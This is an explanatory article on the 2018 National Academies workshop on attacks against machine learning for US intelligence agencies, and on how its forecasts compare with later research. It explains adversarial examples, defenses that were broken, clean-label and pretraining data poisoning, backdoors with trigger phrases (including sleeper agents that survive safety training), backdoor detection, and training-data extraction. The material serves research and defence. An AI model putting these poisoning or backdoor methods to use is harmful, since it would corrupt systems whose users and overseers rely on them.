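# The National Academies workshop on robust machine learning for the US intelligence agencies (held 2018, published 2019)

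## Who held the workshop, what it was asked and who spoke

On 11 and 12 December 2018, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop in Berkeley, California, on attacks against machine learning and ways to detect and withstand them. The Academies are a private nonprofit that advises the country on science. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The workshop served the US government's intelligence agencies, known collectively as the Intelligence Community. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, paid for it. In *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*, Casola and Ali (2019) summarized the talks of sixteen speakers from universities, companies and one defense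 research agency.

The proceedings are worth reading now mainly because the speakers listed what they thought likely or desirable within three to five years and within five to ten. The first period ended in December 2023 and the second has two years left, so a reader can compare much of the list with what happened. Most of the talks concern images or video.

### The Board, its sponsor and the earlier workshop

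The Academies' Intelligence Community Studies Board was in charge of the workshop. According to an undated brochure, the National Academies' *Intelligence Community Studies Board*, the board's members were expert volunteers from universities, industry and government, and its principal sponsor was ODNI's Director of Science and Technology. The help that agencies could order from the board included answers from individual members of a standing group of experts within two to four weeks, a workshop in four to ten months, and a full study with agreed recommendations in six to eighteen months.

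ODNI funded the 2018 workshop under contract 2014-14041100003-019, and a nine-person planning committee drew up the agenda. Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher at the University of Maryland, chaired the committee. The other members came from IBM, Microsoft, the MITRE Corporation, Alion Science and Technology, the software company Kitware and two universities, and three of them also sat on the Board. The committee was officially called "Ensuring the Quality of Machine-Generated Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data". An analytic product is a report, assessment or forecast that an intelligence agency makes from the data it collects. The committee's name does not mention attacks, although they are prominent in the title of the published volume.

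The name comes from a workshop that the Board held on 9 and 10 August 2017, also with ODNI funding. More than 300 people registered for it, in person or online. According to the National Academies, its speakers discussed how machines might produce analytic products and evaluate them automatically, with special attention to learning from small amounts of data, combining sources, adversaries, and the relationship between people and machines. According to the National Academies' project description, the 2018 workshop was to address "quality concerns" from that meeting. The description does not list those concerns.

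The Board appears to have closed. It was still active in 2024, when the National Academies published its rapid consultation on archival data storage. Its web page, the National Academies' *Intelligence Community Studies Board*, is now labeled "Recently completed", with no date or reason, whereas the page of a working unit, the National Academies' *Center for Advancing Science and Technology (CAST)*, is labeled "In progress". The National Academies has also shrunk. In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that most of the work of five program divisions would move into two centers. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reported that the Academies' operating arm had lost more than 50 federal contracts, cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and had fewer boards and committees. Neither account mentions this Board, so any link between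 the cuts and its closing is a guess.

### Four tasks

The statement of task, which Casola and Ali reprint, gave the committee four matters to put before the speakers. In plain words they were:

1. how well machine learning and natural language processing (the computer analysis of text and speech) can already produce and check analytic products from mixed sources, and notice anomalies in the data;
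2. how to make sure that machine-made products stand comparison with those of trained human analysts;
3. which statistical methods can show how much confidence a conclusion deserves, how uncertain the model is, and how errors in the data carry through to the result;
4. what to do when an adversary manipulates the incoming data in order to sway the product.

The fourth task took up a large part of the two days, while the third was covered least well. Michael Jordan's abstract mentions controlling error rates when making many decisions at once, but no talk in the proceedings deals mainly with how errors in raw data carry through to a finished assessment. This is a considerable gap for an agency that has to attach a level of confidence to its judgments.

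David Isaacson, who represented ODNI, opened the workshop with two worries. The first was deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings of a person made or altered with deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). He thought they could undermine public trust in recordings, and noted that Congress had begun to pay attention. The second was that the agencies had more digital information than their people could vet and process. The worries are connected because machines must do some of the sorting if people cannot read everything, and an adversary then gains by deceiving the machines.

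### The standing of a proceedings

The volume is a proceedings, a record of what people said at the workshop. It contains no findings or recommendations from the Academies, and the opinions in it belong to the individuals who voiced them. Casola and Ali, both on the Academies' staff, wrote it as rapporteurs, and the planning committee only organized the workshop. The Academies give their advice in consensus studies, which represent their position. For those studies, a committee of experts weighs evidence, agrees on findings and recommendations, and submits the text to independent peer review.

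The speakers disagreed about how fragile machine learning is. Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it fragile and its worst-case performance terrible. A day later, Anthony Hoogs of Kitware said that successful attacks do not make machine learning brittle, and he doubted that the technology brings the agencies significant new weaknesses. Both statements appear in the same volume, but neither is the Academies' view.

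Four reviewers, including the speakers Terry Boult and Yunyao Li, read the draft, but some small mistakes remain. For example, a footnote on SystemER, an IBM program that matches records about the same person or company, gives the title of the linked page as "Medium Energy Ion Scattering", a topic in physics. The speakers' own papers are a better source for important technical claims.

### The speakers

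The table groups the sixteen speakers by subject, with their affiliations in December 2018.

| Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Data analysis, measurement and human vision | Michael Jordan and Ruzena Bajcsy (University of California, Berkeley); John Tsotsos (York University, Canada) |
| Attacks on models, and defenses | Joysula Rao (IBM); Anish Athalye (Massachusetts Institute of Technology); Tom Goldstein (University of Maryland); Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley) |
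| Unknown inputs and unfamiliar conditions | Terry Boult (University of Colorado, Colorado Springs); Rama Chellappa (University of Maryland); Judy Hoffman (Georgia Institute of Technology) |
| Forged images and video | Matthew Turek (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency); Hany Farid (Dartmouth College) |
| Forecasts, explanations and systems that people steer | Aram Galstyan (University of Southern California); Anna Rohrbach (University of California, Berkeley); Yunyao Li (IBM); Anthony Hoogs (Kitware) |

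Chellappa, Rao, Li and Hoogs had also sat on the planning committee, so a quarter of the talks came from people who had helped to choose the program. Jordan's talk, which survives only as an abstract, was about combining statistics, where more data is considered a help, with computer science, where it is considered a burden on the machine. Bajcsy described how cameras and mechanical models can measure human movement, for example in patients standing up after spinal surgery, and urged designers to know the limits of their sensors. Tsotsos argued that the brain's wiring runs more from the top down than that of current networks, and that faster chips and larger data sets would not make up for a wrong starting model.

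### The capability matrix

ODNI wanted guidance for its technology investments, and the organizers asked speakers to provide it in a table called the capability matrix, which is an appendix to the proceedings. The table has one row for each contributor, a short-term column covering three to five years from the workshop (roughly 2021 to 2023) and a long-term column covering five to ten years (roughly 2023 to 2028). The agenda included a total of an hour and a half for explaining, preparing and discussing the table.

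The matrix is hard to score as a forecast. Some entries are predictions of what attackers will do, others describe what the contributor would like someone to build, and a few are open questions or the names of software that IBM already had. No entry has a probability, and few include a standard for judging later whether it came about. Farid and Hoffman, among others, left the long-term column empty.

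The table of contributors also has gaps. It lists eleven people, one of whom, Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM, is not on the agenda, and it omits six speakers: Jordan, Bajcsy, Tsotsos, Rohrbach, Goldstein and Song. Omitting Goldstein and Song distorts the picture most, because an official who went straight to the table would miss their warnings. Goldstein had argued that the robustness of any classifier has limits that no design can escape, and Song that none of the more than 100 defenses from the previous 18 months was sufficient.

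### The terms of attack and defense

The talks share a few terms, which one example can introduce. Suppose an agency wants a program that sorts aerial photographs of trucks, buses and tanks by vehicle type. Such a program is a classifier, a trained model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. To train it, engineers collect photographs that people have labeled, feed them to a neural network and compare its answers with the labels. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the error. The engineers repeat this until the network does well on photographs that were not used in training.

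The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates in a feature space. Photographs of trucks should lie close together there, so that the last layer only has to draw boundaries between groups. Boult pointed out that how similar two photographs look often doesn't match how close they are in feature space. Two photographs of a tank may look identical to a person but fall on different sides of a boundary. Adversarial examples exploit this mismatch. They are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them.

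An attacker can act before or after a model is trained. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a photograph given to the trained model so that it mistakes a tank for a bus. Goldstein noted that this fails when the attacker has no control over the photograph. Data poisoning does not need that control. The attacker instead alters or adds training photographs, perhaps through an insider or by posting images online where someone gathering training data will collect them. The network then learns a wrong boundary between classes and may later misclassify an unaltered photograph of a tank. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a certain mark on the tank's roof.

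Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and all its parameters, and can calculate which changes to the pixels will raise the score for "bus". In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may still be able to submit photographs and study the answers. Song explained that even without such access, an attacker can prepare the altered photograph on a different model and try it on the real one.

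Finally, a claim about robustness means little until someone states how much the attacker may change. Let x be the photograph, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let δ be the list of changes, and let f be the classifier. The attacker looks for a δ that satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation size, the largest change the rules allow. Two common measures are L∞, which is the biggest change to any single value, and L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker shifts every one of them by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the change is about 0.03 in L∞ and about 12 in L2, so ε has to be given with its measure. A small ε also doesn't guarantee that a person won't notice the change, and Rao cautioned that L2 does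 not reflect human perception.

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no δ within the stated ε can change the model's answer for a given photograph. Designers of a defense without such a proof know only that it has withstood the attacks they tried.

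## Altered inputs that fool a trained model, and why defenses failed

An evasion attack uses against a network the same calculation that trained it. Gradient descent works out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. An attacker who has the parameters can leave them alone and make the calculation for the photograph instead. The result is a gradient with one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction and the rate at which a small change to that value would raise the error. In symbols, the attacker looks for

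max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class, f now stands for the network's scores for all classes, and ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient, cuts the change back if it exceeds ε, and repeats.

Tiny changes can fool a network because their effects add up across many values. Suppose that raising any one of the color photograph's 150,528 values by 1 would move the score for "bus" by only 0.001 on average, up or down. If the attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in the helpful direction, and the network responds roughly in proportion, the score moves by about 4.5, which can easily change the answer. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Athalye said in his talk that a few steps of gradient descent suffice for an attack, according to the National Academies' proceedings, *Detection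 and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019). He saw the same weakness in speech-to-text conversion, reading comprehension and malware detection.

### From pixels to solid objects

A change calculated for one exact set of pixels often stops working when a camera sees the picture from another angle or in another light. Athalye conceded that the evidence on real systems was contradictory, and described a study in which ordinary image transformations restored the correct answer. His own work had already found a way around the problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for one altered input x′ that works on average over a whole range of conditions:

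max E[log P(target class | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen distribution of rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise. E is the average over those draws. The first term rewards an input that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class under most transformations. The second penalizes visible differences, and λ sets the balance. The attacker can't know which transformation the camera will apply, but only needs to know roughly which are likely.

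The method extends to solid objects because the color of each pixel in a computer rendering depends linearly on the object's surface pattern. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient through the rendering and adjust the pattern without changing the shape. The team printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a standard classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. It labeled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and as a baseball in 10. At the workshop, Athalye presented an object that the model misclassified however he rotated it, a slightly stronger result than these counts show. Fooling a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

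### Attacks without the parameters

Keeping the parameters secret does not stop these attacks. An attacker who can submit images and see scores can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the score changes. The simplest method uses two queries for each value in the image, or about 300,000 for one photograph, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Athalye said that even Google's commercial image recognition service, which reveals little about its model, was vulnerable.

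Song's transfer attacks need no queries to the target model, because the attacker prepares the image on a local model that the attacker controls. An image that fools several local models is more likely to fool the target too, because networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses. When a participant remarked that the alterations in her examples were visible, Song agreed that attacks without queries need larger changes, and said that more queries allow subtler ones. According to Casola and Ali, Boult had found that the smallest possible changes rarely carry over to another system, and that transfer improves when the local model has the same structure as the target. Goldstein still called a black-box model the best defense available. This is compatible with the success of transfer attacks, because hiding the model makes an attack harder and more conspicuous but not impossible.

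### Defenses that only hid the gradient

A defense can block gradient descent without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for designs that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. Some of these defenses include a step with no usable derivative, such as compressing the image. The researchers kept that step when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defenses alter the image at random before classifying it. Averaging over many random draws recovered a useful gradient, as it had for the turtle. A few defenses pass the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The researchers attacked these by approximating the chain or searching over different variables.

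Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed without proof that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defense's designers had set for the attacker. One of the six was a detection method that its inventors had not proposed as a defense. The proceedings misattribute the defenses to ICML 2018, the conference where Athalye's paper appeared.

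The results show how misleading the original tests were. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed an attack over all its random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and his co-authors carried out that attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Another defense recoded the pixel values and had a reported accuracy of 80 percent when combined with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The new attack reduced this to 30 percent, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

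The two defenses that worked as claimed both used adversarial training. The stronger one classified 47 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. An ordinary network gets about 95 percent right without an attack. Athalye told the workshop that adversarial training helps to some degree but is hard to scale up.

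Song counted more than 100 defenses in 18 months, none of them sufficient, which fits this record. She added that combining several weak defenses does not necessarily produce a strong one. Her team had proposed a detector for systems that divide a picture into objects. It analyzes random overlapping patches and checks whether the results agree, which they tend not to do if someone has tampered with the image. The proceedings give no figures for it. A defender has to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works.

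### The dispute over Defense-GAN

Chellappa's defense was the one that was only partly broken. *Defense-GAN* (2018) presented the method, which he developed with Pouya Samangouei and Maya Kabkab. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator, G, produces synthetic data, and the other network is trained to distinguish that data from real data. After training on clean images, G can turn a short list of numbers z into a plausible image G(z). To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. The hope is that G can reproduce a handwritten digit, for example, but not the attacker's alterations.

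After Athalye's talk, Chellappa suggested that Athalye revisit the conclusion that defenses are not robust, since one defense had kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chellappa repeated the figure in his own talk the next day and called the approach partially robust. The figure comes from Athalye's paper, where it is the accuracy that remained after one particular attack, so it does not show how accurate the defense would be under other attacks.

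In a second experiment, Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. They found them every time, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect search would pass such an image to the classifier unchanged. Defense-GAN's actual search is inexact and tends to shift the image, which made this attack fail. A cruder attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time. The defense therefore owed much of its success in the other 55 percent of cases to its inexact search.

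A later attack defeated Defense-GAN. In a July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched the generator's images for ones that stay misclassified under small random shifts. Such images also tend to survive Defense-GAN's inexact search. Accuracy fell to 3 percent with the same perturbation size and settings, and to 5 percent with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10 percent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the defense as broken. Chellappa had himself warned the workshop that methods based on MNIST might not work on real vision problems.

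### Goldstein's sphere

Defenses have failed so often that the cause may be more fundamental than poor design. Goldstein asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples, and began with an artificial case. Suppose all possible images are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier divides the sphere into two equal halves, A and B. An image in A is vulnerable if it lies within ε of B. The table gives the shares of vulnerable images for ε = 0.1.

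| Dimensions (n) | Share of the sphere in B or within 0.1 of it | Share of A's images that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | about 84% | about 68% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

In high dimensions almost the whole surface of a sphere lies near its equator. A point's height above the equator is one of its n coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.1 when n is 100. For large n the share in the middle column is therefore approximately Φ(ε√n), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal curve. No other boundary would be more robust than the straight cut, because a theorem from 1951 establishes that, of all regions covering at least half of a sphere, a half sphere covers the least after expanding by ε.

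Goldstein denied that images are vulnerable because they have so many pixels, and his 2018 paper with Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, explains his reasoning. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the sides of the image doubles the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. The image's L2 norm also doubles, so the relative change needed stays the same. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool on the larger digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts, which suggests a weakness in ordinary training.

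The team then compared enlarged digits, with 3,136 values each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both collections have ten classes, yet the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The authors attribute the difference to complexity. Neighboring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images and a classifier can leave wide margins around them. Photographs are more varied and more spread out. The theorem for realistic pixel values includes this as U, the highest density that a class reaches anywhere. For L2 changes, a random image from a class that takes up no more than half the space is misclassified or vulnerable with a probability of at least

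1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If U is large enough, the guarantee disappears.

Real images don't meet the proof's assumptions. They are not evenly spread over a sphere, and they may lie on thin surfaces within the space of possible images, where the density is infinite. The proof also requires the classifier to assign a class to every input, so it doesn't cover one that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could still push images into that category. Even when an image is vulnerable, an attacker may be unable to find the change that fools the classifier. Goldstein's statement that robustness has inescapable limits is sound. But nobody knows U for real photographs, so his suggestion that these limits may be far worse than people intuitively expect is a conjecture supported by experiments.

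Daniely (2025) later proved, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, that convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, very probably have adversarial examples even before training, when their parameters are random. The proof's bound on how far those examples are from the original input depends on how many numbers describe each position in the input. An ordinary color photograph has only three per position, so the bound is too loose to mean much for such images.

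### The case against alarm

Chellappa also objected that adversarial examples were an old subject. Statisticians had long studied outliers, he said, and anyone who knew the time series models of the 1970s should not be surprised that small disturbances can disrupt a model. He thought many of the real-world problems Athalye described could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm.

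Adversarial examples are only partly like outliers. As Boult pointed out, they lie imperceptibly close to the rest of the data rather than far from it, so a test for unusual inputs can easily miss them. A human examiner is a better defense, at least for images that reach one, because a person would not mistake the turtle for a rifle. But the agencies have more material than people can vet. If a program sorts the photographs first, an attacker who wants to hide a tank only has to keep the program from passing the picture on to an examiner.

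Hoogs based his doubts on systems in use. His company had built software that finds and classifies fish in underwater video for the US fisheries service, whose staff collect the footage themselves and know its source. An attacker has little opportunity there, and Hoogs was more concerned about unvetted data, biased users and poor validation. His reasoning is fair for a system whose operator controls the input, but intelligence agencies often photograph things that belong to an adversary, who can repaint them. Hoogs himself listed physical attacks and black-box attacks among the open research questions. He and Athalye were also judging different things, since Athalye accepted that average performance was excellent and called only the worst case terrible.

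### The forecasts against the record

In the capability matrix, Athalye's entries for the first three to five years were more realistic attacks, more principled evaluations of defenses, and defenses with proofs. Goldstein said at the workshop that no certifiable defenses existed, although his paper cites three. The paper also says that these defenses considered only the training images, and that robustness often failed to carry over to new ones. Certified defenses have since become an established subject, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes them in its survey of deep learning theory. One method it covers is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A small alteration to the image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

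The guarantees are real but cover only small changes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of up to 0.5 in L2 distance. Shifting every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 is a change of about 12 by the same measure.

Defenses that come without a proof have steadily become more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 47 percent in 2018. At almost the same perturbation size, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74 percent against a standard set of attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 percent on such images, because some alterations of that size change what the picture shows. Athalye had asked in the long-term entry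 what an adversarial example is, and this result suggests that a distance ε alone is not enough to define one.

Government work has produced more tools and terms than robust systems. In early 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. The program's main public products are tools for testing defenses, including the Armory testbed and additions to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Rao had described at the workshop. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy that divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and covers generative models separately. NIST also warned that the known countermeasures have limits. Defenses for language models have also mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

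For the short term, Chellappa asked for more theory, which has since arrived. For the longer term, he wanted networks that keep changing their configuration at random with guaranteed performance. Randomized smoothing achieves a modest version of this, with a proof, by randomly varying the input instead of the network. Athalye's team had defeated defenses that used randomness without a proof.

Rao forecast attacks that would use AI, operate at larger scale and be harder to detect. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* that attackers of all kinds were already using AI to some degree. It also judged that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques.

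## Poisoned training data and inputs unlike anything in training

Goldstein described to the workshop a form of data poisoning that makes a classifier misread one chosen photograph. In his example, the attacker wants a classifier to call a particular airplane a frog. The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a frog so that it lies close to the airplane photograph in feature space. It still looks like a frog, so whoever labels the training data correctly labels it as one. During training, the network shifts the boundary between the classes to put the altered frog on the frog side, and this puts the unaltered airplane photograph on that side too.

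### Making a poison frog

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out the calculation. Let b be the frog, t the airplane and φ(x) the position of an image x in feature space. The attacker looks for the image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term draws the image toward the airplane in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker needs the network's parameters but not the rest of the training data. An attacker could realistically have those parameters because many developers start from a public network.

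Such developers often freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer for their own classes, in which case one poison is enough. The team tested this on a network trained with 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, a single poison caused the network to misclassify the target every time, while its accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The attack never failed partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could always fit the poison exactly. The team warns that the success rate will not generally be 100 percent on other tasks.

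Retraining every layer makes the attack harder, because it can correct the flaw that the poison exploited in the network's earlier layers. The poison then moves back among the frogs and the airplane stays where it was. To prevent this, the team made 50 poisons from different frogs and blended a faint copy of the airplane into each. Retraining could not separate so many varied images from the airplane, so it moved the airplane toward the frogs along with them. The boundary hardly moved. Goldstein said in his talk that about 50 poisons succeeded roughly 70 percent of the time. In the paper, that figure applies to the 50 airplanes that the network classified with the least confidence before the attack. The rate for randomly chosen targets was 53 percent. The network was also small and classified only 74.5 percent of clean test photographs correctly.

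A human auditor would probably miss the attack because the label is right, the photograph looks normal and the model does as well as before on other images. The auditor also doesn't know which airplane the attacker has in mind, so doesn't know what faint outline to look for. The attack's main weakness is that it works on one particular photograph, and an adversary can rarely know in advance exactly which picture an intelligence agency will take. When a participant asked whether a slightly different picture of the same airplane would also fool the network, Goldstein replied that his team was still working on a broader version.

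### Backdoors and the search for them

A backdoor removes that restriction, because any input with the trigger will work. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, gives an example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but an adversary has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

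Josyula Rao (spelled Joysula in the proceedings) explained that ordinary testing doesn't reveal a backdoor because standard test data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model performs well on it. According to the National Academies, Rao said the best detection methods required trusted training data, and named activation clustering as one protection. Activations are the values that a network's internal units take when it processes an input. The defender runs all the training images of one class through the network, records the activations in a late layer and uses a program to sort them into two groups. In a poisoned class, the genuine images tend to fall into one group and those with the trigger into the other, because the network uses different features to reach the same label. The method requires the training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. It also requires enough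 poisoned images to form a group, so a single poisoned image would probably go undetected.

Rao pointed out that a model's owner can use the same effect to watermark the model. The owner trains it to give a prearranged wrong answer to a few secret images, which barely reduces its accuracy. If a competitor's model gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy.

IARPA presented its own program on backdoors, TrojAI, to potential contractors in February 2019, two months after the workshop. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The program focused on finished models, because organizations often get models from outside without seeing the training data, and it largely excluded screening that data. NIST and other testers prepared sets of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams submitted software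 to tell them apart.

Two approaches to detecting backdoors proved most successful. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. If a suspiciously small change is enough, the model may contain a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

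The detectors were less reliable than their best scores suggest. In a round on language models, which are trained to predict text, the top four programs separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance fell to roughly chance in the worst case. Such backdoors may still be good enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to the detectors' performance.

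Internal activations also helped detect backdoors in language models. The testers used 40 models with known backdoors to measure how well a simple linear test on the activations could tell whether a backdoor was active. The average score was 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had built the test with examples containing the trigger, and a real defender would have to find the trigger first.

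TrojAI also found that clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. These "natural Trojans" caused false alarms. Nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues cite Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments, in which backdoors survived standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognizing their triggers. Partial removal is possible. In the 2026 Anti-BAD Challenge, a contest in removing backdoors, the winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 on a measure that combines removal with preserved usefulness, but only 76.21 on its weakest task.

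### How little poison a language model needs

Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, to which anyone can contribute. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish.

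With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1 percent, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers retrained a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

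Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behavior. Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors planted this early. Further training on clean text also weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. But later training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. In one run described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison made up 0.1 percent of the initial training text of a model with 4 billion parameters. After that initial training, the attack succeeded in only 0.2 percent of tests, with 32 attempts per test, so a check at that point would have found almost nothing. The success rate rose to 22.5 percent after the next stage, in which the model learned from example answers, and was still 20 percent two stages later.

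*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoned text does depend on model size and on how far training has progressed. But it measured how well models predict clean text, so it does not contradict the result about triggers.

The attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that they must survive web crawling, text extraction and quality filters, and proposes a way to measure how many do. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put new pictures there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01 percent of a collection of 400 million images this way would cost only about $60.

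In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries advised organizations to record where their training data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect tampering. These measures would reveal a picture that someone swapped after the data was collected, but not a poison frog that its maker altered before posting it, because the signature would certify the altered picture.

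### Secrets in a trained model

An attacker may also want to steal training data. Song described a language model trained on emails that contained credit card and social security numbers. Casola and Ali report that an attacker could recover the numbers just by querying the model, because a large network can memorize individual records.

Her team's remedy was differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Suppose that two data sets, D and D′, differ only in one person's record, and that M is a training procedure with some randomness. In its strictest form, differential privacy requires that

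P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^κ · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible models. If κ is close to zero, the finished model reveals almost nothing about whether that person's record was in the data. Engineers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each record on a training step and adding random noise, which tends to cost some accuracy. Rao cautioned that differential privacy protects individuals but not information in the aggregate. For an intelligence agency this is a serious limit, since the name of a secret project may appear in thousands of records.

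Nathalie Baracaldo's only entry in the capability matrix was "extraction attacks in learning models", within three to five years. This could mean extracting the training data or a copy of the model. If she meant the data, the forecast came true early, in 2020, when a team that included Song recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released publicly.

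### Inputs that belong to no known class

Boult began with inputs that nobody has tampered with. An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the classes it knows. Its last step, called softmax, turns the score sᵢ of each class into

exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

and these values always add up to 1. A classifier that knows only trucks, buses and tanks will therefore divide all its confidence among those three when it sees a fishing boat. The obvious solution is to reject any answer with low confidence, but Boult cautioned against it. The confidence mostly reflects which side of a boundary between known classes the input lies on, and an input can be far from that boundary and equally far from every known example.

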